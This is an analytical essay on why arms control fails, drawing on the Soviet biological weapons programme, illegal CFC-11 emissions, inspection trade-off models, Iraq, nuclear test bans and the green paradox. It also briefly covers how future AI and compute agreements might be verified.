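The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to the West. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in May 1990, and their experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, left Russia in 1992. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Russia has since withdrawn the admission, and its official position is that the Soviet Union never had an offensive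 programme.

The chance of detection was low for most of two decades, and the penalty turned out to be small. According to CISSM, the two Western governments told Soviet officials that they wanted to settle the matter quietly. They didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, who was struggling to hold the country together. Yeltsin later promised to dismiss several officials responsible for the programme but never did. If Soviet leaders foresaw a response like this, their position was closer to the top row of the table, where deterring a violation with a gain of 6 requires an 86 percent chance of detection, and even a good inspection system might have failed to deter them.

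United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme after the 1990–91 Gulf War and forced the government to admit it. Smithson cites this case against the view, held by many governments, that no inspection system can work for biology because the same equipment makes weapons and vaccines. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to let the inspectors in. The Biological Weapons Convention still had no comparable inspectors in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification.

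### Why Soviet leaders expanded it

Nobody outside Russia has seen most of the relevant documents. Much of the evidence comes from former Biopreparat scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed for a history of the programme, none of whom had access to top-level decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the two historians could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

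The explanation that best fits the inspection game is that Soviet leaders saw a chance to gain an advantage no other country would have. Zilinskas argues that weapons other countries did not know about, and so could not defend against, could give the Soviet Union an edge in a major war. Smithson cites Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, who thought biological weapons offered surprise at a fraction of the cost of other arms. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly told colleagues in 1971 that the country would cooperate with the capitalists for a while but continue its large military programmes. CISSM also mentions an account by the Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko suggesting that the government signed the convention intending to deceive.

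But the Soviet armed forces showed little sign of having waited for this opportunity. According to CISSM, the defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the new programme and partly continued with its old methods. Everything it produced in quantity came from the older work. It is also unclear how the ministry would have used the new weapons. Davis writes that long-range missiles were available to carry them before 1985, while Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that engineers never finished the missile system most often mentioned. CISSM suggests that the effort may have been the work of a weapons bureaucracy out of control.

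A second explanation is that scientists promoted the weapons to get money for research. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew the West was moving ahead in genetics and that Soviet laboratories needed money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the decision. Several thought he had no personal interest in the weapons and wanted power and research funds.

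This explains the timing well, since the important discoveries in genetic engineering came in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It also explains why a programme that the army hardly wanted grew so large, but not why the leadership agreed to it. Ovchinnikov had to persuade people who cared about military strength, and he argued that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering for weapons too.

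A third possibility is that Soviet leaders believed the United States was cheating. Davis writes that they could not believe the Americans would be so foolish as to give up the weapons. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, regularly told weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on such weapons. As late as 1990 a secret memorandum to Gorbachev contained the same claim.

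Some of these people were probably sincere. However, CISSM notes that the KGB briefings never included any evidence, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services had seen enough raw reports to know that the American programme was over. They may have kept this from the generals and politicians, since exaggerating foreign threats was a reliable way to get money. The belief also doesn't fit well with a wish for deterrence, because a secret arsenal could not have deterred the Americans from using theirs. At most, it could have let the Soviet Union retaliate.

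Leitenberg and Zilinskas think an American deception operation may have reinforced Soviet officials' belief that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, and they call the operation "a horrendous mistake". From about the mid-1960s, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed false information to Soviet intelligence. According to CISSM, they added the claim of a continuing programme after Nixon's announcement. The operation ended in mid-1971, after a participant in the arms control talks heard about it and alerted the White House.

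The dates fit, but there is no evidence that the operation had any influence. None of the available Politburo documents mentions it, nor does any surviving account of Ovchinnikov's memorandum or the decision that followed. None of the former insiders had heard of it. An effect is still possible, since most of the archives are closed and politicians often receive intelligence without being told its source, but without evidence the operation doesn't deserve much weight.

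The scientists' lobbying seems the best-supported of these explanations, because it has the most witnesses and accounts for the odd shape of the programme. But it depended on the others, because Ovchinnikov would have found it harder to persuade leaders who trusted the Americans, or who saw no use in a weapon the Americans had given up.

### Whether the convention caused the expansion

Zilinskas usually places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971, though he also gives 1972. Smithson dates the decree to 1971. On either account, the decision came before the convention took effect and probably before anyone signed it. A decree of August 1967 had already reviewed the American programme and called for Soviet preparations to match it. The convention therefore cannot explain why Soviet leaders first wanted a larger programme. Those who approved the expansion in 1971 may still have expected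 a treaty, since their government accepted the idea of one that year.

Nixon's renunciation is a more plausible cause than the treaty because it came earlier and was what removed the American weapons. In the inspection game, *g* rises when Sudland disarms, whether or not it has signed an agreement. But Zilinskas suggests that the renunciation may also have strengthened the Soviet officers who considered biological weapons pointless, because the Americans had given lack of military usefulness as a reason for stopping.

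The convention probably did more to shape the programme after 1972. The work was now illegal, so the Soviet government kept it more secret than its nuclear weapons and needed a civilian front. Meanwhile, according to Davis, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let experts on biological weapons retire or move elsewhere. This made detection less likely and left the West less prepared for a surprise attack, which made such an attack more valuable. The programme continued to grow, and in 1987 Gorbachev approved a five-year plan costing about a billion dollars.

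Without a convention, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have kept its biological weapons programme, which it had already run for more than 40 years. The programme might have been smaller if Western governments had stayed alert, or larger if the United States had gone back to competing. The case is strong evidence that a ban without verification can leave a covert programme undisturbed for decades, but much weaker evidence that a ban can create one.

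### Illegal CFC-11

Secret production under the Montreal Protocol went differently. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. By 2010 the protocol's parties had reported ending all production for uses that release it into the air. NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency, recounts in *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* how a team there led by Stephen Montzka found that emissions were rising again when they should have been falling. Annual emissions had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes, to about 59,000 tonnes a year in 2014–16.

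Further measurements traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* concludes that factories had probably made new CFC-11 in violation of the protocol. The Chinese government then cracked down on production, as Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, from about 70,000 tonnes a year to 52,000. The 2018 figure is well above the earlier estimate for 2014–16, so emissions may have kept rising in between, or the two studies' estimates may not be directly comparable. Emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*, which is more than half of the global drop.

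The ban may have made cheating more valuable here too, since a factory that carries on after its competitors stop has the remaining customers to itself. But the wind carries the escaped gas to other countries. Stations in South Korea and Japan took the measurements that identified eastern China, so scientists did not need China's permission. A biological weapons laboratory gives off no comparable signal. Smithson notes that these buildings have few distinctive features on the outside, so inspectors have to go inside, which can harm a country's security even if it has nothing illegal to hide.

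The CFC-11 producers were also in a weaker position than Biopreparat, which the Soviet state ran and protected. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the Chinese government ran the CFC-11 factories. The profits presumably went to the companies, so the government had good reason to act against them once the public evidence embarrassed it.

Even so, the factories operated for years. The unexpected emissions began around 2012, and the scientists reported them in 2018. CFC-11 also leaks from old refrigerators and foam, so researchers had to estimate those leaks before they could tell that emissions were higher than expected.

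Other gases are harder to judge because the protocol still allows factories to make them as ingredients for other chemicals. One of these is carbon tetrachloride, which also destroys ozone. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples to estimate that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes of it a year, more than a decade after the ban on uses that release it. Some of this may have leaked from permitted production. Air samples can show how much gas is escaping, but officials still have to find the factories and check whether they are breaking the rules.

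## Why countries refuse the inspections that would catch cheating

A government that wants to prove it is keeping an agreement can let foreign inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman argue that this undermines the usual explanation of why arms control is rare, which is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspectors who could enter any building without notice would catch cheating at once and would cost far less than an arms race. If rivals still can't agree, they must have some other reason to keep inspectors out.

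Coe and Vaynman argue that countries refuse inspections because of a transparency-security trade-off. An inspection open enough to prove compliance may also weaken the inspected country by revealing its secrets. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may learn how to attack the base.

### What a workable inspection has to do

In the model, Norland might arm, and Sudland might respond by attacking or arming too. In each period, Sudland offers terms for settling their disputes, and Norland decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to work on a weapon in secret. Under an arms control agreement, Norland gives up the weapon in return for better terms, which Sudland withdraws if it catches Norland cheating.

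If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, Sudland can offer enough to keep Norland honest when

(*q* + *p*(1 − *q*))*S* ≥ *qG* − *k*.

Here *q* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *p* is the chance that Sudland detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most Sudland can offer. *G* is how much better off Norland would be with the weapon than if Sudland caught and punished it, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward Norland can expect to lose by cheating. Norland loses the reward even if the work succeeds, because in the model a newly armed country reveals its weapon to bargain harder.

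Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 0.5. If Norland has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, *p* must be at least 17 percent. If better engineers raise that chance to 20 percent, *p* must be at least 44 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The agreement must also meet a security requirement. The more Sudland's inspectors see, the better Sudland would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, Sudland would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Norland foresees this and won't allow that much access. Suppose Sudland reaches that point once its inspectors see enough to detect 30 percent of secret work. With the weaker engineers, any detection rate from 17 to 30 percent satisfies both requirements, but with the better engineers no rate does. The countries then reach no agreement, even though both would prefer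 one.

If satellites and spies can already detect enough, the two countries don't need inspectors. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the model implies that the countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, Sudland would see Norland begin to arm and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. This assumes that Sudland stays equally ready to respond. Western governments did not stay as ready after 1972, when they cut back their intelligence work on biological weapons.

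### Iraq after 1991

Because of the trade-off, a country with nothing illegal to hide may still refuse inspections, and its rival then has to judge whether it is hiding a secret weapons programme. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance of such a programme, and that any country with one would refuse. A refusal then raises the probability of a programme to 95 percent if only 5 percent of innocent countries would also refuse, but to just 56 percent if 80 percent of them would.

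After the 1990–91 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It kept sanctions in place and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the country. The United States had good reason to want thorough inspections, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war and concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

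But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

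The Foreign Service Journal (2010) recounts that American analysts came to assume Iraq was evasive because it had weapons to hide. In 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they were not reassured because they knew how well Iraq could hide things. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in March 2003.

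Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and there would have been no war, if inspections had not endangered Saddam's regime. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which also draws on the captured records, argues that Saddam stopped making concessions mainly because he came to believe that nothing would end the sanctions. In August 1991 he complained that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq was also hiding real violations at that time, secretly destroying weapons and admitting only what it thought its opponents already knew. The chapter gives some weight to Saddam's fears for his own safety, but mainly after 1998, when the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted him gone.

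*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a similar trap, in which Saddam was unlikely to get sanctions lifted if he admitted more and could not get them lifted if he kept denying. In the model, Norland complies because Sudland rewards compliance. If Saddam expected no reward, an agreement would have failed even with inspections that revealed no secrets.

Scholars also disagree about why the United States went to war. Debs and Monteiro, in *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, hold that its main aim was to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, rejects that explanation and attributes the war to a wish to preserve American status and reputation. Better inspections could have prevented the war only if something like the first view is right. Even on that view, Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 and the United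 States still invaded. The trade-off explains well which sites Iraq closed to inspectors. Obstruction probably strengthened the case for war, but it is hard to show that obstruction was decisive.

### Three inspections or seven

A dispute over inspections also helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union proposed three visits a year in August 1960. In November 1961 it withdrew the proposal, saying the West wanted only to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*.

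The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean (1963), explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the early American figures came from asking for one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists claimed there were no more than 60 such tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20.

In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three on-site inspections a year. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately suggested two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), President Kennedy backed Dean and offered safeguards to keep inspectors from spying on their way to the sites. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to seven.

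The gap between three and seven visits a year was small but not trivial. Suppose five of a year's 60 unidentified tremors were secret explosions, and inspectors chose which tremors to visit at random. Three visits would give them a 23 percent chance of reaching at least one explosion site, and seven would give them a 47 percent chance.

Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In a July 1962 telegram reproduced in the office's *Editorial Note*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, said Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the United States wanted to locate his missiles. "Probably more important," Thompson added, "he wants to conceal his relative weakness."

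On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

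At the same meeting, Khrushchev offered to let Western inspectors into railway junctions, ports and airfields to guard against a surprise attack, if Soviet inspectors could work in the West. Harriman asked whether the offer included missile bases, and Khrushchev said no. If he meant the offer, he objected more to inspectors near particular secrets than to inspectors in general.

Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on Soviet territory, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

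Besides spying, another obstacle was that many American officials wanted to go on testing. Khrushchev told Thompson he did not think the Pentagon wanted an agreement. In a 2026 article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Mark Daley describes both proposed numbers of inspections, three and seven, as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept.

### How much arming the trade-off explains

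Governments had tried to hide weakness before. Between the world wars, France wanted any limits on armies and air forces to come with inspections. Britain had considered such inspections effective in Germany but refused them at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. If France found out, it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

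Britain did agree to limit battleships. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, so other countries could check compliance through spies and newspapers, without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off helps explain why the great powers limited large warships but not tanks or aircraft.

They estimate that the arms races in their three cases (Iraq and the United States, the great powers between the wars, and the Cold War superpowers) account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They infer that the trade-off could be responsible for a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. But the 40 percent is the total cost of these races. Better inspections would have saved only part of it, because agreements would have left some of the spending untouched and the rivals had other reasons to keep arming.

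### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every military technology also has civilian uses. They ask how easily outsiders can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, judging by what the technology looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. They also ask how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the military uses are hard to recognise, and the more widely the technology is used, the more they will learn about things other than cheating.

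Their data set covers 24 technologies that countries have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, so there are 29 cases in all. These examples show the pattern:

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
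| Many uses | Warships: agreements without inspectors | Cyber weapons, and spacecraft since 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Of the five cases they place there, only biological weapons have a treaty, and that treaty has no inspectors. Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from outside, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from other activities, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. When West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, they were worried only about nuclear secrets.

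During the 1970s, it became harder to tell what a spacecraft was for. Early satellites did few jobs, and American intelligence could usually identify their purpose. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much sensitive information. Talks failed in 1979, 1982 and 1989.

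Vaynman and Volpe score 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for technologies in the top right corner they predict an obstacle that is severe but often surmountable, so either success or failure can count in their favour. They score both the failed 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers and the successful nuclear agreement as strong support.

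The two studies also give different reasons why the superpowers could limit missiles in the 1970s after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the missiles moved into underground silos while the rockets stayed on open launch pads. The two changes happened at about the same time and probably reinforced each other.

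Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because inspectors would have to look inside AI systems to tell military from civilian ones, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest limiting what countries do with AI instead of what they possess, although other countries could then respond only after the damage was done. Limits on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems) may be easier to check. Daley points out that large data centres are visible and depend on a concentrated chip industry. But a single data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

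### Checks that reveal only compliance

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on Soviet and American medium-range missiles. It later decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and radar. Negotiators can weaken this trade-off between catching cheating and protecting secrets by designing checks that reveal less.

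The Americans then proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Both sides understood that some violations might go unnoticed, but they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Soviet leaders had also come to see inspection as less dangerous, concluding that their generals were resisting it mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

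Another option is to inspect only places with few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information for an attack. A neutral inspector could also promise to report only whether a country is complying. That works only if both sides trust the inspector, which the CIA's use of UNSCOM has probably made harder.

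Sealed instruments avoid some of these problems, but someone has to check them. In 1963 Khrushchev still accepted automatic earthquake recorders, known as "black boxes", after rejecting every human inspector. Kennedy had replied that the three recorders Khrushchev offered were too few and in the wrong places, and he also wanted outside observers to visit them periodically with portable seismometers.

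Daley sees the same difficulty in a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. Special hardware might confirm how chips had been used without revealing what the model had learned, but better AI would help the monitors infer other things from the same reports. For example, a series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The monitors could also store the data and reanalyse it years later with better systems.

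Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley thinks it is still conjecture whether this could work against a determined government.

A partial reply to Daley's worry is that a country loses only the secrets that its rivals could not have learned without the inspection. If AI also helps rivals learn more from satellite pictures, hiring and electricity use, the country will have fewer secrets left to protect. Thompson made a similar argument to Khrushchev in 1962, telling him that whatever advantage the Soviet Union got from secrecy was a "wasting asset".

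## Racing to finish before limits take effect

A country that expects a limit has a reason to finish the restricted work before the limit takes effect, while the work is still legal and inspectors aren't looking for it. Economists call changes in behaviour before a rule applies anticipation effects. Rushing is the one that matters most here. An announced limit makes acting now more attractive by reducing the value of waiting. Companies rush too, for example by stockpiling chips before export controls begin.

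### A deadline for ten projects

Norland has ten weapons projects, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each costs 3, so Norland plans to carry out the seven worth more than 3, at a rate of one a year. Then it signs a treaty that bans all such projects starting in a year. Rushing raises each project's cost to 5, so Norland rushes only the five worth more than 5 and completes them all before the ban begins.

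The ban has cut Norland's total from seven projects to five. Compared with what it would have done without a treaty, Norland has dropped two projects and moved four others up to the first year. Anyone who looks only at that year sees five projects instead of one, and may conclude that the treaty has started an arms race.

The outcome depends on how much rushing adds to a project's cost. If it added nothing, Norland would complete all seven projects and the ban would change only their dates. If it added 4, only three would be worth doing. Longer notice usually makes rushing cheaper, so more projects are finished before the ban takes effect.

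A deadline can even raise the total number of projects carried out. Suppose Norland has two further projects, each with an even chance of being worth 12 and otherwise worthless, and it won't learn whether either is valuable until after the ban begins. Without a ban, it would wait and on average carry out one of the two. With a ban, it has to decide now, when each project is worth 6 on average and costs 5 in a hurry, so it does both in case they turn out to be valuable.

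### The green paradox

The best-studied version of this argument concerns fossil fuels. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn coined the term "green paradox" for the possibility that policies meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels will speed up global warming, because their owners will sell sooner. The effect depends on how the burden of a policy changes over time (Sinn 2015, *The Green Paradox*).

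An owner who can sell a barrel of oil for $60 today or $120 in 15 years does equally well either way if money in the bank doubles over that time. A tax of $30 that starts in 15 years leaves $90 for the later sale, which is worth only $45 today, so the owner sells now. If the same $30 tax applies from today, an immediate sale brings in only $30, so the owner waits. A tax that starts at $15 today and doubles over the 15 years doesn't affect the timing.

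Sinn believes the paradox explains why the inflation-adjusted price of oil was about the same in April 2015 as just before the price jump of May 1979. This similarity is weak evidence for the paradox, since many things affect oil prices. For example, Sinn mentions that owners who fear losing their fields in a coup also have a reason to sell early.

Later studies of prices did find the effect. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found that the prices of coal futures (contracts for later delivery) rose abnormally when a climate bill collapsed in the United States Senate in April 2010. He estimates that the prospect of the law may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. However, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened the same week, which makes it hard to isolate the bill's effect on fuel prices.

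In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) avoided relying on a single event by using daily prices from a betting market on whether the United States would adopt a cap-and-trade system for emissions by the end of 2010. The implied probability ranged from zero to 57 percent. When it rose, oil futures prices fell, even for delivery two years later. They calculate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2 percent, though an earlier version of the paper gave 2 to 4 percent. By their estimate, the debate alone increased oil use by 8 million tonnes. Because the bill never became law, it brought no later restraint to offset this increase.

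The evidence on investment is mixed. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) found that climate policies cut listed oil and gas companies' investment by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019. But *Burn now or never?* (Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues) found that after the Paris climate agreement of 2015, the fossil fuel firms that talked most about climate change on calls with investors invested 30 to 40 percent more than the rest.

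According to Adolfsen and colleagues, the first study compares oil and gas companies with firms in other industries, many of which benefited when oil prices fell around the time of the Paris Agreement. The second study avoids that problem by comparing fossil fuel firms with one another. But it can't show whether the industry as a whole invested more, since the less exposed firms may have just made deeper cuts. *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms* (Le Lann, 2026) suggests that the type of policy matters. Firms with domestic oil and gas fields invested more in extraction when their governments strengthened renewable energy subsidies, but European firms with domestic fields invested less when governments committed to phasing out fossil fuel heating.

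Expected limits can reduce investment because a new oil well may take many years to repay its cost, so an owner who expects demand to fall may never drill it. In a model by the economist Ryan Kellogg, oil producers who foresee a 75-year decline in demand initially invest 2 percent less and extract less in total than if the decline had surprised them. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are exceptions and speed up. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) also finds that a gradually rising carbon price causes at most a small green paradox.

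Sinn was therefore probably right about the incentive to rush, but it seldom seems strong enough to raise emissions overall. We should expect rushing mainly where people can finish quickly with what they already have. The clearest cases come from nuclear testing, where a laboratory with a device and a prepared site may need only weeks to carry out a test.

### The autumn of 1958

On 22 August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban. The talks were to begin on 31 October, which left ten weeks. The laboratories used the time to run a test series in Nevada called Hardtack II. The Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War* lists eight tests in September and 29 in October, including four on 30 October. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II* describes one more device, Adams, which hung armed beneath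 a balloon all through 31 October until the crew lowered and disarmed it shortly after midnight.

The Soviet Union was also testing. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that it had tested intensively in the Arctic from late September to the end of October and had continued at another site after the talks began. The deadline may explain only part of this, because the Soviet Union had announced in March that it would halt its own tests, and said that continued Western testing freed it to resume.

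The evidence of an American rush is unusually direct. John McCone chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1958), he told Eisenhower that officials had reviewed their needs "in light of the anticipated test suspension". He asked for nine nuclear detonations, six of which were already planned for the autumn, and up to seven safety tests, which check that a weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. Eisenhower approved the request on 29 August. According to the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation HARDTACK II*, the final series had 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments, so it more than doubled in two months.

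The rush was smaller than the number of tests suggests, however. The yields on the Department of Energy's list total about 46 kilotons for all 37 tests. Poplar, a single test in the Pacific that July, had a yield of 9,300 kilotons. McCone also reported that officials had dropped a high-yield missile warhead test that the Defense Department wanted.

The suspension probably reduced American testing overall. The United States conducted 32 tests in 1957 and 77 in 1958. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the 1958 total partly to the expected moratorium and partly to the momentum of the arms race. There were no tests in 1959 or 1960, so the total for 1958 to 1960 was 77, compared with 96 had testing continued at the 1957 rate. Some of this reduction was only a postponement. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States conducted 96 tests in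 1962 alone.

### The Threshold Test Ban

In 1974 American officials negotiated time to rush through large nuclear tests before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. General Ernest Graves, who oversaw the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission, recalls in *Engineer Memoirs*, an oral history published by the Army Corps of Engineers (Graves, 1997), that the first proposal he heard was for a limit of 50 kilotons. The laboratories thought a limit that low would make it much harder to improve their designs, and the figure rose to 150.

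Graves also saw that the laboratories would need to complete their larger tests before the limit applied. He and his colleagues insisted on an 18-month delay and won extra money for high-yield tests during that time. The laboratories had trouble finishing the programme, but he considered it a success overall. The actual delay was almost 21 months, from the signing on 3 July 1974 to the planned starting date of 31 March 1976, according to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976).

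Graves's account is good evidence of intent, because he was one of the people who asked for the delay. It is less clear how many tests the treaty added. He said the time was to complete programmes that needed high-yield tests, so without a treaty the laboratories might have done much of this work later. By then, both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, which made the limit easier to accept.

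### The Comprehensive Test Ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. France had stopped testing in 1992. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests and said France would sign the treaty once they were over. France carried out six between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996, despite protests around the Pacific.

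France ran the tests partly to collect data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. It would have needed the data much less if it could have kept testing, so the coming ban created part of the demand, as it did for Norland's two insurance projects. Chirac was more willing to test than his predecessor, François Mitterrand, and might have resumed testing even without a treaty, but the treaty best explains why France ran a short final series.

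China seems to have kept testing nuclear weapons at its usual pace until the test ban treaty was nearly ready, rather than rushing to finish. It tested twice in 1992, once in 1993, and twice a year from 1994 to 1996. Its last test was on 29 July 1996, and it began a moratorium the next day.

India's nuclear tests of 11 and 13 May 1998 are the most disputed case. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. India objected to this rule and refused to sign. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, the countries that had ratified it could meet to discuss how to speed up the process. Some Indians expected heavy pressure to sign by that meeting, in late 1999. On this view, the entry-into-force rule pushed India to test while it still could.

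However, India faced no approaching legal limit, since it had not signed the treaty. By refusing to ratify, it could keep the treaty from taking effect for anyone. The rule gave India a deadline only if its leaders expected to give in to pressure to join.

The dates also count against the claim. India prepared to test in late 1995 but stopped after American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington objected. Negotiators settled the entry-into-force rule only the following summer, so it could not have influenced those preparations, though the expected ban may well have.

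The Bharatiya Janata Party came to power in March 1998 after promising to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, and its government conducted nuclear tests within two months. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified the tests to President Bill Clinton by pointing to China and Pakistan. His government would probably have tested at some point without the treaty, though perhaps not so soon.

### Ways to prevent a rush

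The simplest remedy is for governments to apply a limit as soon as they announce it. Adolfsen and colleagues recommend a short delay between announcing climate policies and applying them. They cite modelling by Bauer and others in which the green paradox matters more when the delay exceeds ten years and the policies are weak.

But companies may need time to replace equipment, and legislatures need time to ratify treaties. People who would lose from a limit may accept it only if it starts later, as Graves's account suggests. In Norland's case, a ban with a year's notice allows five projects and an immediate ban allows none. But if Norland would reject an immediate ban, it would carry out all seven projects, so negotiators who cannot get an immediate ban should accept the delay.

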